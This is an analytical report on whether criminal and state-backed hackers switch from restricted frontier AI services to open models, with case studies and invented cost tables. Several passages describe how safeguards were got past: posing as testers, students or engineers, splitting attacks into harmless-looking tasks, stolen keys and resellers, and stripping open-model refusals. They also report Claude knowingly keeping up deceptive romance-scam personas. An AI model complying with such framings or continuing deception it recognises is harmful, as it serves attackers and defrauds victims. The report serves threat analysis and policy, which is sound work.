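In July 2026, Unit 42 published the clearest recorded case of an actor moving from restricted frontier services towards a more permissive model. The operator, apparently one person, lives in Zhuhai in southern China and describes themselves as a security researcher. They maintain an automated service that collects news of serious software flaws, so they are much closer to a skilled lone operator than to an opportunist.

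The operator gave instructions over the messaging app Telegram to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model run commands and work through many steps. Hermes Agent used a DeepSeek model. The operator had also set up access to four other Chinese model families (Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax) but barely used them.

They had also tried Western services. The operator connected to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through an intermediary that made them harder to trace. The recovered Claude Code history has only ten entries, which are connection tests, checks on the model and one request to install software. None of them shows Claude refusing an attack. However, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after continued attempts it disabled an account it believes belonged to this campaign.

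Unit 42 infers that these controls probably led the operator to choose DeepSeek. That is plausible, but the order of events isn't known. Someone in Zhuhai who already used DeepSeek to filter vulnerability news might have chosen it anyway, because it is cheap, officially available there, and can be used without an intermediary.

Unit 42 counted attempts against more than 460 targets. That total covers both the work DeepSeek did on its own and attacks the operator ran by hand, and the two had very different results.

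In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek first tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations on the internet, one of which ran a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because that installation lacked the settings the flaw depends on. DeepSeek then judged the program a poor target, compared ten families of software and picked a popular tool for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese installations and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the pages that the attack needed were behind a login. DeepSeek scanned more than 50 others without finding a way in. The recovered record ends there, with no systems compromised in the autonomous phase.

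The operator did better with ordinary methods, using search tools, their own scripts and direct attacks. They took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a programming tool. They returned to one Malaysian government body over several days. Unit 42 could not confirm any other successes, though the operator had deleted a list of further targets.

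Codex may have helped with the attacks that worked, while the open model ran the ones that failed. The operator had given Codex full access to the folders where they developed attack code, and Unit 42 notes that those folders match the successful campaigns. The Codex conversations are missing because the operator had switched off local storage. OpenAI says it refused some requests, but that does not establish what it did with the others.

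Unit 42 still takes the autonomous phase seriously. It estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, and says the attacks narrowly failed because of how the targets were set up. That explanation is generous to DeepSeek, since a capable human attacker might have noticed before scanning that the flaws only worked on unusually configured machines. But the record shows a lone operator getting an open developer's model to search, choose and attack with almost no supervision, and a campaign that costs little can still be worthwhile after many failures.

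When asked over Telegram to share some files, DeepSeek's agent started a file server in the operator's home folder, which exposed their keys, target lists and attack scripts to anyone who looked. The case became public because Unit 42 found the server.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but this operator sent every request to DeepSeek's own service, so the company could have read the requests and closed the account. The case therefore shows a move to a less restrictive host, not that the operator could self-host a model of that size or wanted to. Of the three conditions for substitution, only access is clearly met. The model complied, but nothing it did alone succeeded, and the operator's manual work did better.

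A company's hosted service doesn't always use its own model. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude in July 2026, mainly from people who used certain coding tools, and of saving the answers to train its own models. There is no sign that this happened to the operator in Zhuhai, because Anthropic doesn't name Hermes Agent among those tools and the recorded attack came two months earlier. But if the accusation is right, some people who choose DeepSeek to avoid Claude's restrictions may be getting answers from Claude.

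### Fraud and extortion on a frontier service

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminal groups that could have used an open model but relied on Claude. The report covers only people who used Claude, so it would not include a group that had moved entirely to its own model.

In the largest fraud case, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personalities, run by Claude, talking with at least 25,000 people. Each user had a message quota, which they could pay to refill. The company advertised the apps as fully human. It also hired real people for video calls and other proof that the profiles were genuine, and put them in the same feed, with roughly one real person for every three AI profiles.

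The company used different models for different jobs. Claude held the conversations, sending about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. A small model from another developer suggested three short replies at a time for the hired workers, who tapped the one they wanted. It also scored faces for attractiveness and checked photographs. A third model made the profile pictures. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the other models were open. The small model's replies didn't have to be very good, since a person checked each one before sending it, while Claude had to stay in character through long conversations unsupervised.

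Claude hardly ever refused. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed that the company was charging people under false pretences. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character, including when a user disclosed a serious illness. A company whose requests look this harmless doesn't need a model without safeguards. It did have to get around Anthropic's account rules, because Anthropic doesn't serve China, so it bought access from resellers.

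A hosted open model would also have been affordable. If each message took 50 written tokens and 1,000 tokens of reading, GLM-5.3 would have cost about $3,800 for the two weeks at Featherless' prices, or 15 cents per victim. The token counts are guesses, and GLM-5.3 wasn't yet available in April, but the open models available then had similar prices. Cost probably wasn't the reason the company stayed with Claude. It may have found that Claude held people's attention for longer, or it may have had a reseller it liked. Now that Anthropic has banned the accounts, the company could test whether an open model works as well.

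A smaller 2025 case, which Anthropic compares with this one, followed the same pattern. Somebody ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. Hughes and colleagues also found that AI most affected crime that was already highly automated, including some romance scams, fake social media accounts and search result manipulation.

Extortion groups had a different reason to stay with restricted services. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. When they found a victim's Claude keys during a break-in, they switched to those keys for their own work. The key that lasted three weeks was used to attack other organisations and to work on an online shop for stolen payment-card details. A stolen key gives a group free use of a strong model, and the activity appears under the victim's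 name. An open model on rented processors would cost money and leave a customer record with the rental company.

Resellers need a steady supply of such keys. The fake "Claude" seller in Anthropic's report stole its customers' login details and sold them to other resellers.

One Russian-speaking criminal, who had attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, went further to get a frontier model. They had stolen about 26 GB of data from one victim and wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. They then tricked an AI company's automated testing system into exposing its keys to several commercial models, and used those keys to continue their attacks. Over about four days, they tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies. They said they wanted access to a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released, and they tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed.

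This person used a free framework for automated attacks and knew how to connect it to any model they liked. They could have hosted an open model themselves or used a single extortion payment to pay a host to run one. Anthropic doesn't report why they wanted the unreleased model so much. A few months' lead matters most for work like finding new flaws in well-defended systems, and a criminal who expects a seven-figure ransom can justify a lot of effort to get that lead.

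## Why do state-backed groups use open models, and why do they still want frontier ones?

A government has more ways than a criminal to get a strong model without anyone else's restrictions. It can pay for the hardware, since renting eight H200s, enough to run GLM-5.3, costs about $266,000 a year, under 3% of the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state institution (OC4). A government can also employ people to remove a model's safeguards and train it further, and it can afford the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed in its tests of gpt-oss.

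Most of the state-backed groups that investigators have caught used DeepSeek because it was cheap and rarely refused requests. They also used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, usually by lying about what the work was for.

### What a state can get at home

Governments differ in how much AI they can get at home. According to Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025*, China has its own hardware suppliers, Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, while Russia buys on the grey market and North Korea relies on illicit purchases and Russian help. Chinese companies also make most of the strongest open models.

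The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China deliberately publishes open models, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries depend on them. Its report has an annex on the Chinese military's cyber force and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The committee belongs to a rival government, and outsiders can't check all of its material because some is classified. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that several Chinese security companies claim to have built hacking models equal to Anthropic's Mythos.

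Chinese developers have recently become more cautious about what they publish. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*) that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had cut back the hacking abilities of their newest models. A month earlier, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

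The proposed export ban wouldn't stop a developer from giving its own government a stronger version. If the ban takes effect, Chinese state-backed groups could have better models than the ones Russian, Iranian or criminal hackers can download. So far there is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has supplied hackers with a special model.

### Stealing a closed model

A government that stole the weights of a closed frontier model could run the model without the developer monitoring its activity or banning its accounts. It could also remove the safeguards as easily as from an open model.

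In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing security reviews, reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had done the reviews without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company reveals little about its security to avoid helping attackers, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how hard the models would be to steal.

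Google had found no sign by early 2026 that state-backed groups had breached a frontier model, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. This is weak reassurance, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the developer might not notice. Chinese hackers are interested in AI companies' secrets, and CrowdStrike linked them to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

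A group that stole a frontier model would still need processors to run it. Open models currently trail closed ones by about four to seven months, after which a free download would be about as good as the stolen model. A spy service might think a few months' lead worth the effort for one important operation, but for routine work it would probably be simpler to wait.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a cheaper way to copy a closed model. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). Google blocked attempts to distil Gemini throughout 2025, but traced them to private companies and researchers, not state hacking groups, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to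 augment attacks*. If the US agencies are right, state-backed groups have less need to steal weights, because they can download open models trained partly on closed models' answers.

### TeamT5's evidence on DeepSeek

The most direct evidence that state-backed groups use open models comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks Chinese hackers. Bloomberg reported its findings in August 2026, in a story that NDTV republished as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 said that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware.

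The hackers preferred DeepSeek for its low cost and weak refusals. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called it "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He said Western models were highly sought after but took much more effort to get around.

TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from some of the groups. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write attack code. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A better model adds little to tasks like mapping domains. A third group, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

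The doubling is much harder to interpret, because the story doesn't give the number of attacks, the period or the starting point. The groups may have received more orders from Beijing, or TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which counts every intrusion attempt on government networks, recorded 2.4 million a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. That is a rise of about 10%, although TeamT5's count and the bureau's measure different things and may cover different periods.

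More attacks also don't necessarily mean more break-ins, because automation lets attackers fail many times with little effort. Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts in one AI-assisted run against Microsoft 365 accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The group still went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

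TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model. The story also doesn't distinguish between groups that used DeepSeek's own service and groups that ran the model themselves, so it isn't evidence that state-backed hackers self-host.

The researchers had seen no attack involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. K3 had been out for only a few weeks, so they may not have come across one yet. Cost is a convincing explanation for some groups, but an intelligence agency could easily afford the sixteen H200s that K3 needs, which rent for about $44,000 a month. K3 was also poor at building working attacks when British and American government institutes tested it, so hackers may have had little reason to pay more for it.

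The savings from DeepSeek are easier to document. A group that scans thousands of targets can make about 70 runs on DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one on Claude Opus, based on AISI's estimated costs for its simulated network attack.

### What American models gave them

The best-known state-backed operation involving AI used Claude. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Just Security describes how the hackers split the work into small tasks and got Claude to do them by presenting them as efforts to fix security flaws. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

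Other Chinese groups have since used Claude in much the same way. TeamT5 found that a group it calls Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company, set up a machine with standard security-testing tools, and had Claude use them to move through the company's network. The hackers posed as an engineer running a test, the same excuse the inexperienced hacker in Addis Ababa used. In a separate case, a suspected Chinese group used Claude Code inside a victim's network to steal passwords and write decoy files. It connected through a reseller, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

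Google reported that hackers backed by China, Iran, Russia and North Korea misused Gemini during 2025, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. Some got Gemini's help by posing as students in hacking competitions. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to research victims and write phishing emails based on their biographies. A North Korean group used it to look up cybersecurity and defence companies and the details of particular jobs there.

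By May 2026 some of this work had become more technical. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check code that exploits them. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably managed a network of hijacked devices used to hide its traffic. Google still found that hackers most often use AI for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary customers do.

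OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about accounts it banned in 2025, which overlapped with known groups and appeared to serve Chinese intelligence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and fix their code. They worked faster and probably made fewer language errors, but OpenAI saw no sign that they gained abilities beyond well-documented public techniques. Many open models could have done the same work.

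Convenience is a weaker explanation for the use of Claude in the two main espionage cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used Claude at every stage, from choosing phishing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operators intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

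The group was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two component manufacturers and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. Then it spent several days taking the system apart to learn its design and suppliers.

In the other case, Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. Agents examined the software, wrote attack code and tested it on laboratory copies. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public material on a schedule, including US military and government documents, and summarised it in the style of intelligence reports.

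Anthropic doesn't say outright that the Changsha group worked for the Chinese state. The collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but the operators concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is unusual for a foreign espionage service.

Skilled hackers should need a frontier model less than beginners do, because they can correct a weaker model's mistakes. But this takes time, and even a state has a limited number of experts. A model that can rebuild malware or search for flaws overnight lets a few experts run many operations at once. Open models also did worse on AISI's long attack than on its short tasks, so groups that want agents to work unattended have the most to gain from a frontier service.

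Anthropic's evidence doesn't measure that advantage, because Anthropic knows what the groups did with Claude but not how well they would have done with DeepSeek. All of the operations used familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, and in some of Anthropic's most serious cases a person directed every step. Open models had also caught up with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks by mid-2026, so a group starting the same work at the end of that year would have less need for Claude.

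### Using several models at once

State-backed groups can use more than one model. In June 2026, hackers running a suspected Chinese espionage campaign against Taiwan and Thailand used both Claude Code and DeepSeek. They told Claude Code to create, test and improve copies of login pages, according to Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*. In Thailand, they broke into a government system and took employees' names and national ID numbers. Claude Code can send its requests to other companies' models, so its use alone doesn't establish that Claude did the work.

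Artex, a free hacking tool published in July 2026, makes it easier to switch between models. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Microsoft has seen several Chinese and North Korean groups use it, including Salt Typhoon, which broke into US telephone companies. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise* explains that Artex works with any AI model. A group that loses access to one model can keep the tool and its stored instructions and connect another, although a weaker model may follow the instructions less well.

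This also means an Artex attack isn't evidence of a move to open models. In December, US officials told the New York Times that hackers linked to China were suspected of using Artex against several US agencies, but neither the tool nor the suspected link to China shows which model they used.

A model's home country affects secrecy as well as price. A Chinese group that uses Claude risks exposing its targets to an American company that shares intelligence with the authorities. Groups have accepted that risk, perhaps because false accounts and resellers make them hard to identify. A Russian group that uses DeepSeek's service would also have to trust a foreign company, so it has more reason to run the model itself.

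Hackers can also use AI mainly for preparation. The security company Bitdefender studied SilkParasite, a group that uses AI to support stealthy espionage. According to Lawfare, the group develops and tests its own tools and regularly changes its servers and encryption to avoid detection. Much of this development happens on the group's own machines, so it could keep trying with a weaker model without alerting a target.

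The public record probably makes American services look more popular among state hackers than they are, because American developers publish reports on the groups they catch. As a rough check, the *2025 APT Annual Landscape Report* (2026) from NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, found obvious signs of AI use in 11 of the 72 active hacking groups the company tracked in 2025. That count excludes groups whose AI use left no obvious signs, which might include groups that used a local model to write better emails.

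### "State-backed" can mean ten people

Some groups that work for governments could not afford the hardware an intelligence service can buy. The security company CyCraft found thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive belonging to a Chinese start-up with about ten employees. The start-up sold hacking tools to at least four hacking groups for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). Activity linked to one of those groups overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

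During an attack on a Western think tank, the start-up's staff copied an employee's Signal message database. They asked ChatGPT to help write a module to decrypt it. A larger organisation might have had a specialist for this.

If each of the four groups bought one tool, the start-up took in between $178,000 and $296,000. Renting enough processors to run GLM-5.3 for a year would cost about that much, before salaries. Renting the sixteen processors K3 needs would cost roughly the price of the start-up's cheapest tool each month. A company like this would have good reason to use a hosted model, and TeamT5's explanation that K3 is too expensive fits it much better than it fits a ministry.

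The Changsha operators weren't an elite service either. Two were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job at a Chinese security company. They were skilled enough to build an automated search for new flaws, but Anthropic doesn't report that they had their own hardware or model.

Other contractors are much larger. Integrity Tech, which has been linked to the hacking group Flax Typhoon, holds 20.4% of China's market for cybersecurity training, according to RUSI, a British defence research institute. A company with that many trainers could probably retrain a model or hire people who can.

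Contractors can automate reconnaissance without AI, as a group called QTFY did. It worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military, and it built a system that spread scanning across many machines. Lee writes that the group operated from 2018 until June 2026, so its engineers had done this years before AI agents could.

A contractor with weak AI skills may get useful tools from someone else. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Cyber menu 2025* notes that Chinese groups share tools so widely that investigators often can't attribute a tool to one group, and that investigators increasingly name the companies that supply the tools. So one capable supplier with a ChatGPT account can improve attacks by several groups that have never used AI.

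### What the provider can no longer see

When a group uses a frontier service, the developer can keep a record of its requests. Anthropic could see the Russian group's attacks and its planning, including which organisations the group was considering as targets. Anthropic could pass that information to governments and other companies, who could warn the potential victims, and it could then ban the accounts.

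A developer usually can't see what a group does after it switches to another developer's model. The Chinese users whom OpenAI banned in 2025 had also been researching how DeepSeek could automate mass phishing, including building target lists from web pages. OpenAI could see this research in their ChatGPT conversations but couldn't tell whether they went ahead or which model they used.

If the users went through DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have seen and banned them, but according to Lee, the companies behind Chinese models don't publicly report criminal use of their products. If the users ran the model themselves, nobody could have done either.

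When investigators can't identify the model behind an attack, they don't know which company might hold the logs or be able to close the account. This happened after an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers had got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test. Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated, could describe the agents' work in detail but couldn't identify the model.

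Bans are also less effective against state-backed groups than they look. Google found hackers using automated sign-ups and relay services to get anonymous access to premium models and replace accounts as they lost them. A banned group still has its target lists, stolen passwords and written workflows. The ban slows the group down, and the developer learns what to look for next, but the group can return or take its work to another model.

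Investigators still have evidence from the victims' networks and from the hackers' mistakes. TeamT5 obtained the groups' scripts and logs, and CyCraft found screenshots that the start-up had left on a public drive. AI-driven attacks can also be easy to notice, since agents send a lot of traffic and try almost everything they find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that this may change when developers build future versions to avoid detection.

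## Do restrictions mainly deter the least capable actors?

A ban may delay a state-backed group by a few days but end a beginner's plan altogether. Many people therefore say that restrictions on frontier services mostly stop those who weren't very dangerous anyway. This is true for some tasks, but the argument depends on counting a restriction as effective only if the person gives up.

### Four effects of a restriction

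Someone who meets a restriction may give up, switch to a weaker tool, which now often means an open model, or wait until open models catch up with the service that refused them. Their attempt to use the service may also expose them, because the provider has a record of their requests and account. One person can experience several of these outcomes. For example, a fraudster who loses an account might use a weaker open model for a few months, then regain their earlier capability when a better one comes out.

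Strictly speaking, a restriction deters only the people who give up, but it can also reduce harm in three other ways. An attacker with a weaker tool fails more often, and one who waits gives defenders time to fix their systems. When a provider catches someone misusing its service, it can warn the victims.

A provider can expose only people who use its servers. Anthropic disclosed misuse of Claude in September, and according to CBS News, it could find and report that misuse partly because it runs the model itself.

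Refusing requests and monitoring users therefore conflict. A provider that refuses at the first suspicious request learns little and may send the person to a model that nobody monitors. If it lets the work continue for a while, it learns about the targets but helps the attacker. Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on the information. OpenAI noticed the Tumbler Ridge attacker and banned the account, but the attacker opened another.

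### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. They show how the choice works and are not estimates of real success rates.

A task pays $10,000 if it succeeds. An unrestricted frontier service costs $100 to use for it. An open model costs $600 to set up and succeeds less often. For each actor, the value of trying is:

value = chance of success × $10,000 − cost

| | Opportunist | Criminal group | State-backed group |
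|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with the frontier service | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Value at a cost of $100 | $2,900 | $4,900 | $5,900 |
| Chance with the open model | 5% | 35% | 55% |
| Value at a cost of $600 | −$100 | $2,900 | $4,900 |
| Loss when the frontier service refuses | $2,900 (all of it) | $2,000 (41%) | $1,000 (17%) |

The opportunist gives up, because using the open model would lose money on average. The criminal group and the state-backed group switch to the open model and earn less. A state doesn't usually hack for cash, so for the third column $10,000 represents the task's value to the government.

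With a $600 setup cost, the opportunist needs a 6% chance of success to break even but has only 5%, so they narrowly give up. If the setup cost falls to $50, their expected profit from using the open model is $450, and they switch too. The cost per job can fall that far if they use a hosting company or spread one $600 setup over a dozen jobs.

At $50, the restriction deters nobody, but it cuts the opportunist's success rate from 30% to 5%. The criminal group's loss falls to 30% and the state-backed group's to 8%. Counting only the people who gave up would make the restriction look like a failure, although it prevented five in six of the opportunists' successes.

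The $600 figure also applies only if someone else has already removed the open model's safeguards. If the criminal group had to pay the $4,400 Anthropic spent altering GLM-5.3, it would lose an average of $1,500 on a single job. To avoid that loss, it would have to spread the cost over several jobs or download a copy that someone else had altered.

### Buying a way back in

Real actors can also try to get back into the frontier service. ReliaQuest found a seller asking up to $600 for an account meant for vetted defenders. Suppose each actor in the example can buy one for $600 and use it at no further charge. If the offer is a scam or the developer closes the account, the buyer loses the $600 and falls back on their next best option.

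The opportunist would otherwise give up, so the account is worth buying if it has more than a 20% chance of working. The criminal group can use the open model instead, so it needs the chance to be above 29%. The state-backed group loses so little by using the open model that it needs the chance to be above 55%.

The least capable people therefore have the most reason to risk trying to regain access. This fits the documented cases, in which most of the refused beginners reworded their requests or used someone else's account, leaving more evidence with the provider.

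### What waiting is worth

Waiting for an open model makes sense only if the opportunity lasts until the model comes out. Suppose an open model as good as the frontier service comes out in six months. Each month there is a 10% chance that the opportunity disappears, perhaps because the target fixes the flaw the actor planned to exploit. The chance that the opportunity lasts six months is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

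Waiting is then worth about $1,280 to the opportunist, $2,340 to the criminal group and $2,870 to the state-backed group. Only the opportunist does better by waiting than by using the weaker model now, and opportunists are the least likely to plan six months ahead. A state-backed group can attack now with the weaker model and again later with the better one.

In hacking, open models have matched restricted ones after a short delay. Kommersant reports that Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate the delay at 5 to 13 months, longer than most other estimates. In July, AISI cautioned that its measurements couldn't predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out the next month and built complete browser attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview. Graphistry, which had tested the earlier GLM-5.2, told Axios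 in June that GLM-5.2 was the first open model the company would recommend for "frontier-like" security work.

AISI calls the lag a preparation time for defenders. If they don't use it, the attacker has lost only a few months.

### When the task is easy

On an easy task, a restriction deters almost nobody. Suppose both models succeed 90% of the time for all three actors, and the task still pays $10,000. After costs, the frontier service is worth $8,900 and the open model $8,400, so if the frontier service refuses, everyone switches to the open model and loses about 6% of the value. If setup costs $50, the open model is worth more even when the frontier service doesn't refuse.

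If an easy task pays $500, somebody who wants to do it once won't spend $600 setting up a model, but a fraudster who does it every day will. On easy tasks, a restriction therefore stops only people who want something once and don't know of a cheap host or an altered model that runs on a laptop.

### The people in the middle

In the $10,000 example, the opportunist loses the most, in dollars and proportionally. This result assumes that the opportunist has a 30% chance of success with the frontier service. On harder tasks, they may fail with any model, in which case a restriction makes little difference to them.

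Another invented example adds the skilled lone operator. A difficult break-in pays $100,000, and the job costs $1,000 with the frontier service or $3,000 with the open model.

| | Opportunist | Skilled lone operator | Criminal group | State-backed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with the frontier service | 2% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Value | $1,000 | $29,000 | $39,000 | $49,000 |
| Chance with the open model | 0% | 8% | 28% | 45% |
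| Value | Gives up | $5,000 | $25,000 | $42,000 |
| Loss | $1,000 (all of it) | $24,000 (83%) | $14,000 (36%) | $7,000 (14%) |

The opportunist is still the only one who gives up, but the lone operator loses 24 times as much. The refusal prevents two successes per hundred opportunists and 22 per hundred lone operators. Counting only the actors who stop trying would therefore miss most of the restriction's effect.

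This result depends on the lone operator losing more ability than the criminal group when both move to the open model. The group can hire someone for the part of the job where the model fails, but the lone operator has no one else to do it. But a lone operator who is skilled in that part can correct the model and may lose very little. The lone operator's loss should be largest when a task needs more kinds of expertise than one person has.

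No one has measured whether restrictions mainly deter the least capable actors. The operator in Zhuhai who moved to DeepSeek broke into nothing when the model worked alone but succeeded by hand, which fits that idea. However, nobody knows how the same attacks would have gone with an unrestricted frontier model. Özcan and colleagues report a broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated users with average expertise in a field. People in this middle group know enough to use the help but not enough to do without it.

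With a better frontier model, the opportunist could again lose the most from a refusal. GPT-6.2 Astra, given only a goal, broke into AISI's hardest network in all 12 attempts. If a model like that gave the opportunist a 40% chance of succeeding at the $100,000 break-in, a refusal would cost them $39,000, more than anyone else. Models still rarely acted this independently in real attacks in 2026. Positive Technologies and ITMO University reviewed 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks and found only five in which a model acted alone or nearly alone, some of which were legitimate research or tests.

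The table shows the effect that restrictions probably have most often on each group. This is a judgement based on recorded cases, which leave out nearly everyone who gave up or moved to a private model.

| Group | On a hard task | On an easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill opportunist | Gives up, or keeps trying and exposes themselves | Carries on with a laptop model if they know about it |
| Skilled lone operator | Carries on with a weaker tool, at a large loss, or waits | Barely affected |
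| Organised criminal group | Carries on with a weaker tool for some of the work and buys frontier access for the rest | Barely affected |
| State-backed actor | Exposes itself by using frontier services, and loses little if it switches | Barely affected |

### Refusals also depend on what people say

A refusal often depends on the reason the user gives, so it is less final than the examples assume. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models complied 17% of the time when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the same request claimed to be for research.

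Those figures come from single questions with no retries, so a persistent user would probably get further. Another 15% of all answers contained a warning that the request was dangerous, followed by the full content.

Refusals work best on people who state their purpose or don't think to lie about it. Some of these people are also unskilled, but the hacker in Addis Ababa had little technical skill and still talked his way past nearly every objection.

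An actor who lies to an open model may also not need to alter it. The more effective of the two tricks that Anthropic tried on GLM-5.3 worked 92% of the time. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, weakening the model's refusals directly worked 100% of the time, though under different test conditions. Someone with a single task may gain little from the higher success rate.

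### Is it worth guarding frontier services?

Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wrote this in June 2026, the week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, by putting less effort into strong safeguards and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems. He also argues that a provider can't tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing unless it knows what the user intends.

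Uren's own evidence implies that restrictions are more useful than "unwinnable" suggests. He accepts that attackers can't yet ask an open model to run a fully automated campaign, and says open models mainly speed up expert users. If he is right, a beginner who loses access to a frontier service loses help that an open model can't yet replace.

In the same newsletter, Uren notes that three malware services targeted by police, Bumblebee, SystemBC and DanaBot, came back within about three to six months. He compares the police work to mowing a lawn, but still thinks the takedowns were worthwhile because criminals had to spend time rebuilding, and distrust among them led some sellers to control more tightly who could buy their malware.

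Like takedowns, refusals could be defended as a repeated nuisance that makes crime slower and more expensive. Unlike takedowns, though, refusals also stop defenders, as Hugging Face found when responding to a break-in on its own systems. Police can also take down a criminal service again if it is rebuilt, but nobody can recall an open model.

ReliaQuest takes the opposite view to Uren. It argues that guardrails "don't have to be perfect to be worthwhile", because they still reduce the quality of attacks if they push people from frontier models to weaker or less reliable ones. The criminal group's fall from 50% to 35% in the first example illustrates this. However, ReliaQuest doesn't measure the loss of quality, and many of the forum users it studied seem little affected by it, since they care more that a model reliably complies. ReliaQuest is probably right about difficult break-ins, but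 its argument is weak for fraud, where an open model works just as well.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a position between the two. According to the report, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated people. Similarly, removing a model from a site such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but motivated ones can find another copy.

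That distinction has held up better because it depends more on motivation than on ability. The number of models with their safeguards already removed has grown since the report came out in February 2026, so the skill of removing them matters less each month. A casual user still has to want such a model and know that one exists. That August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) called open models "empirically common for some forms of misuse", so many people have evidently met both conditions.

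Whether restrictions were worthwhile also depends on how much harm the delay prevented. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents but no sudden change in risk, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have happened.

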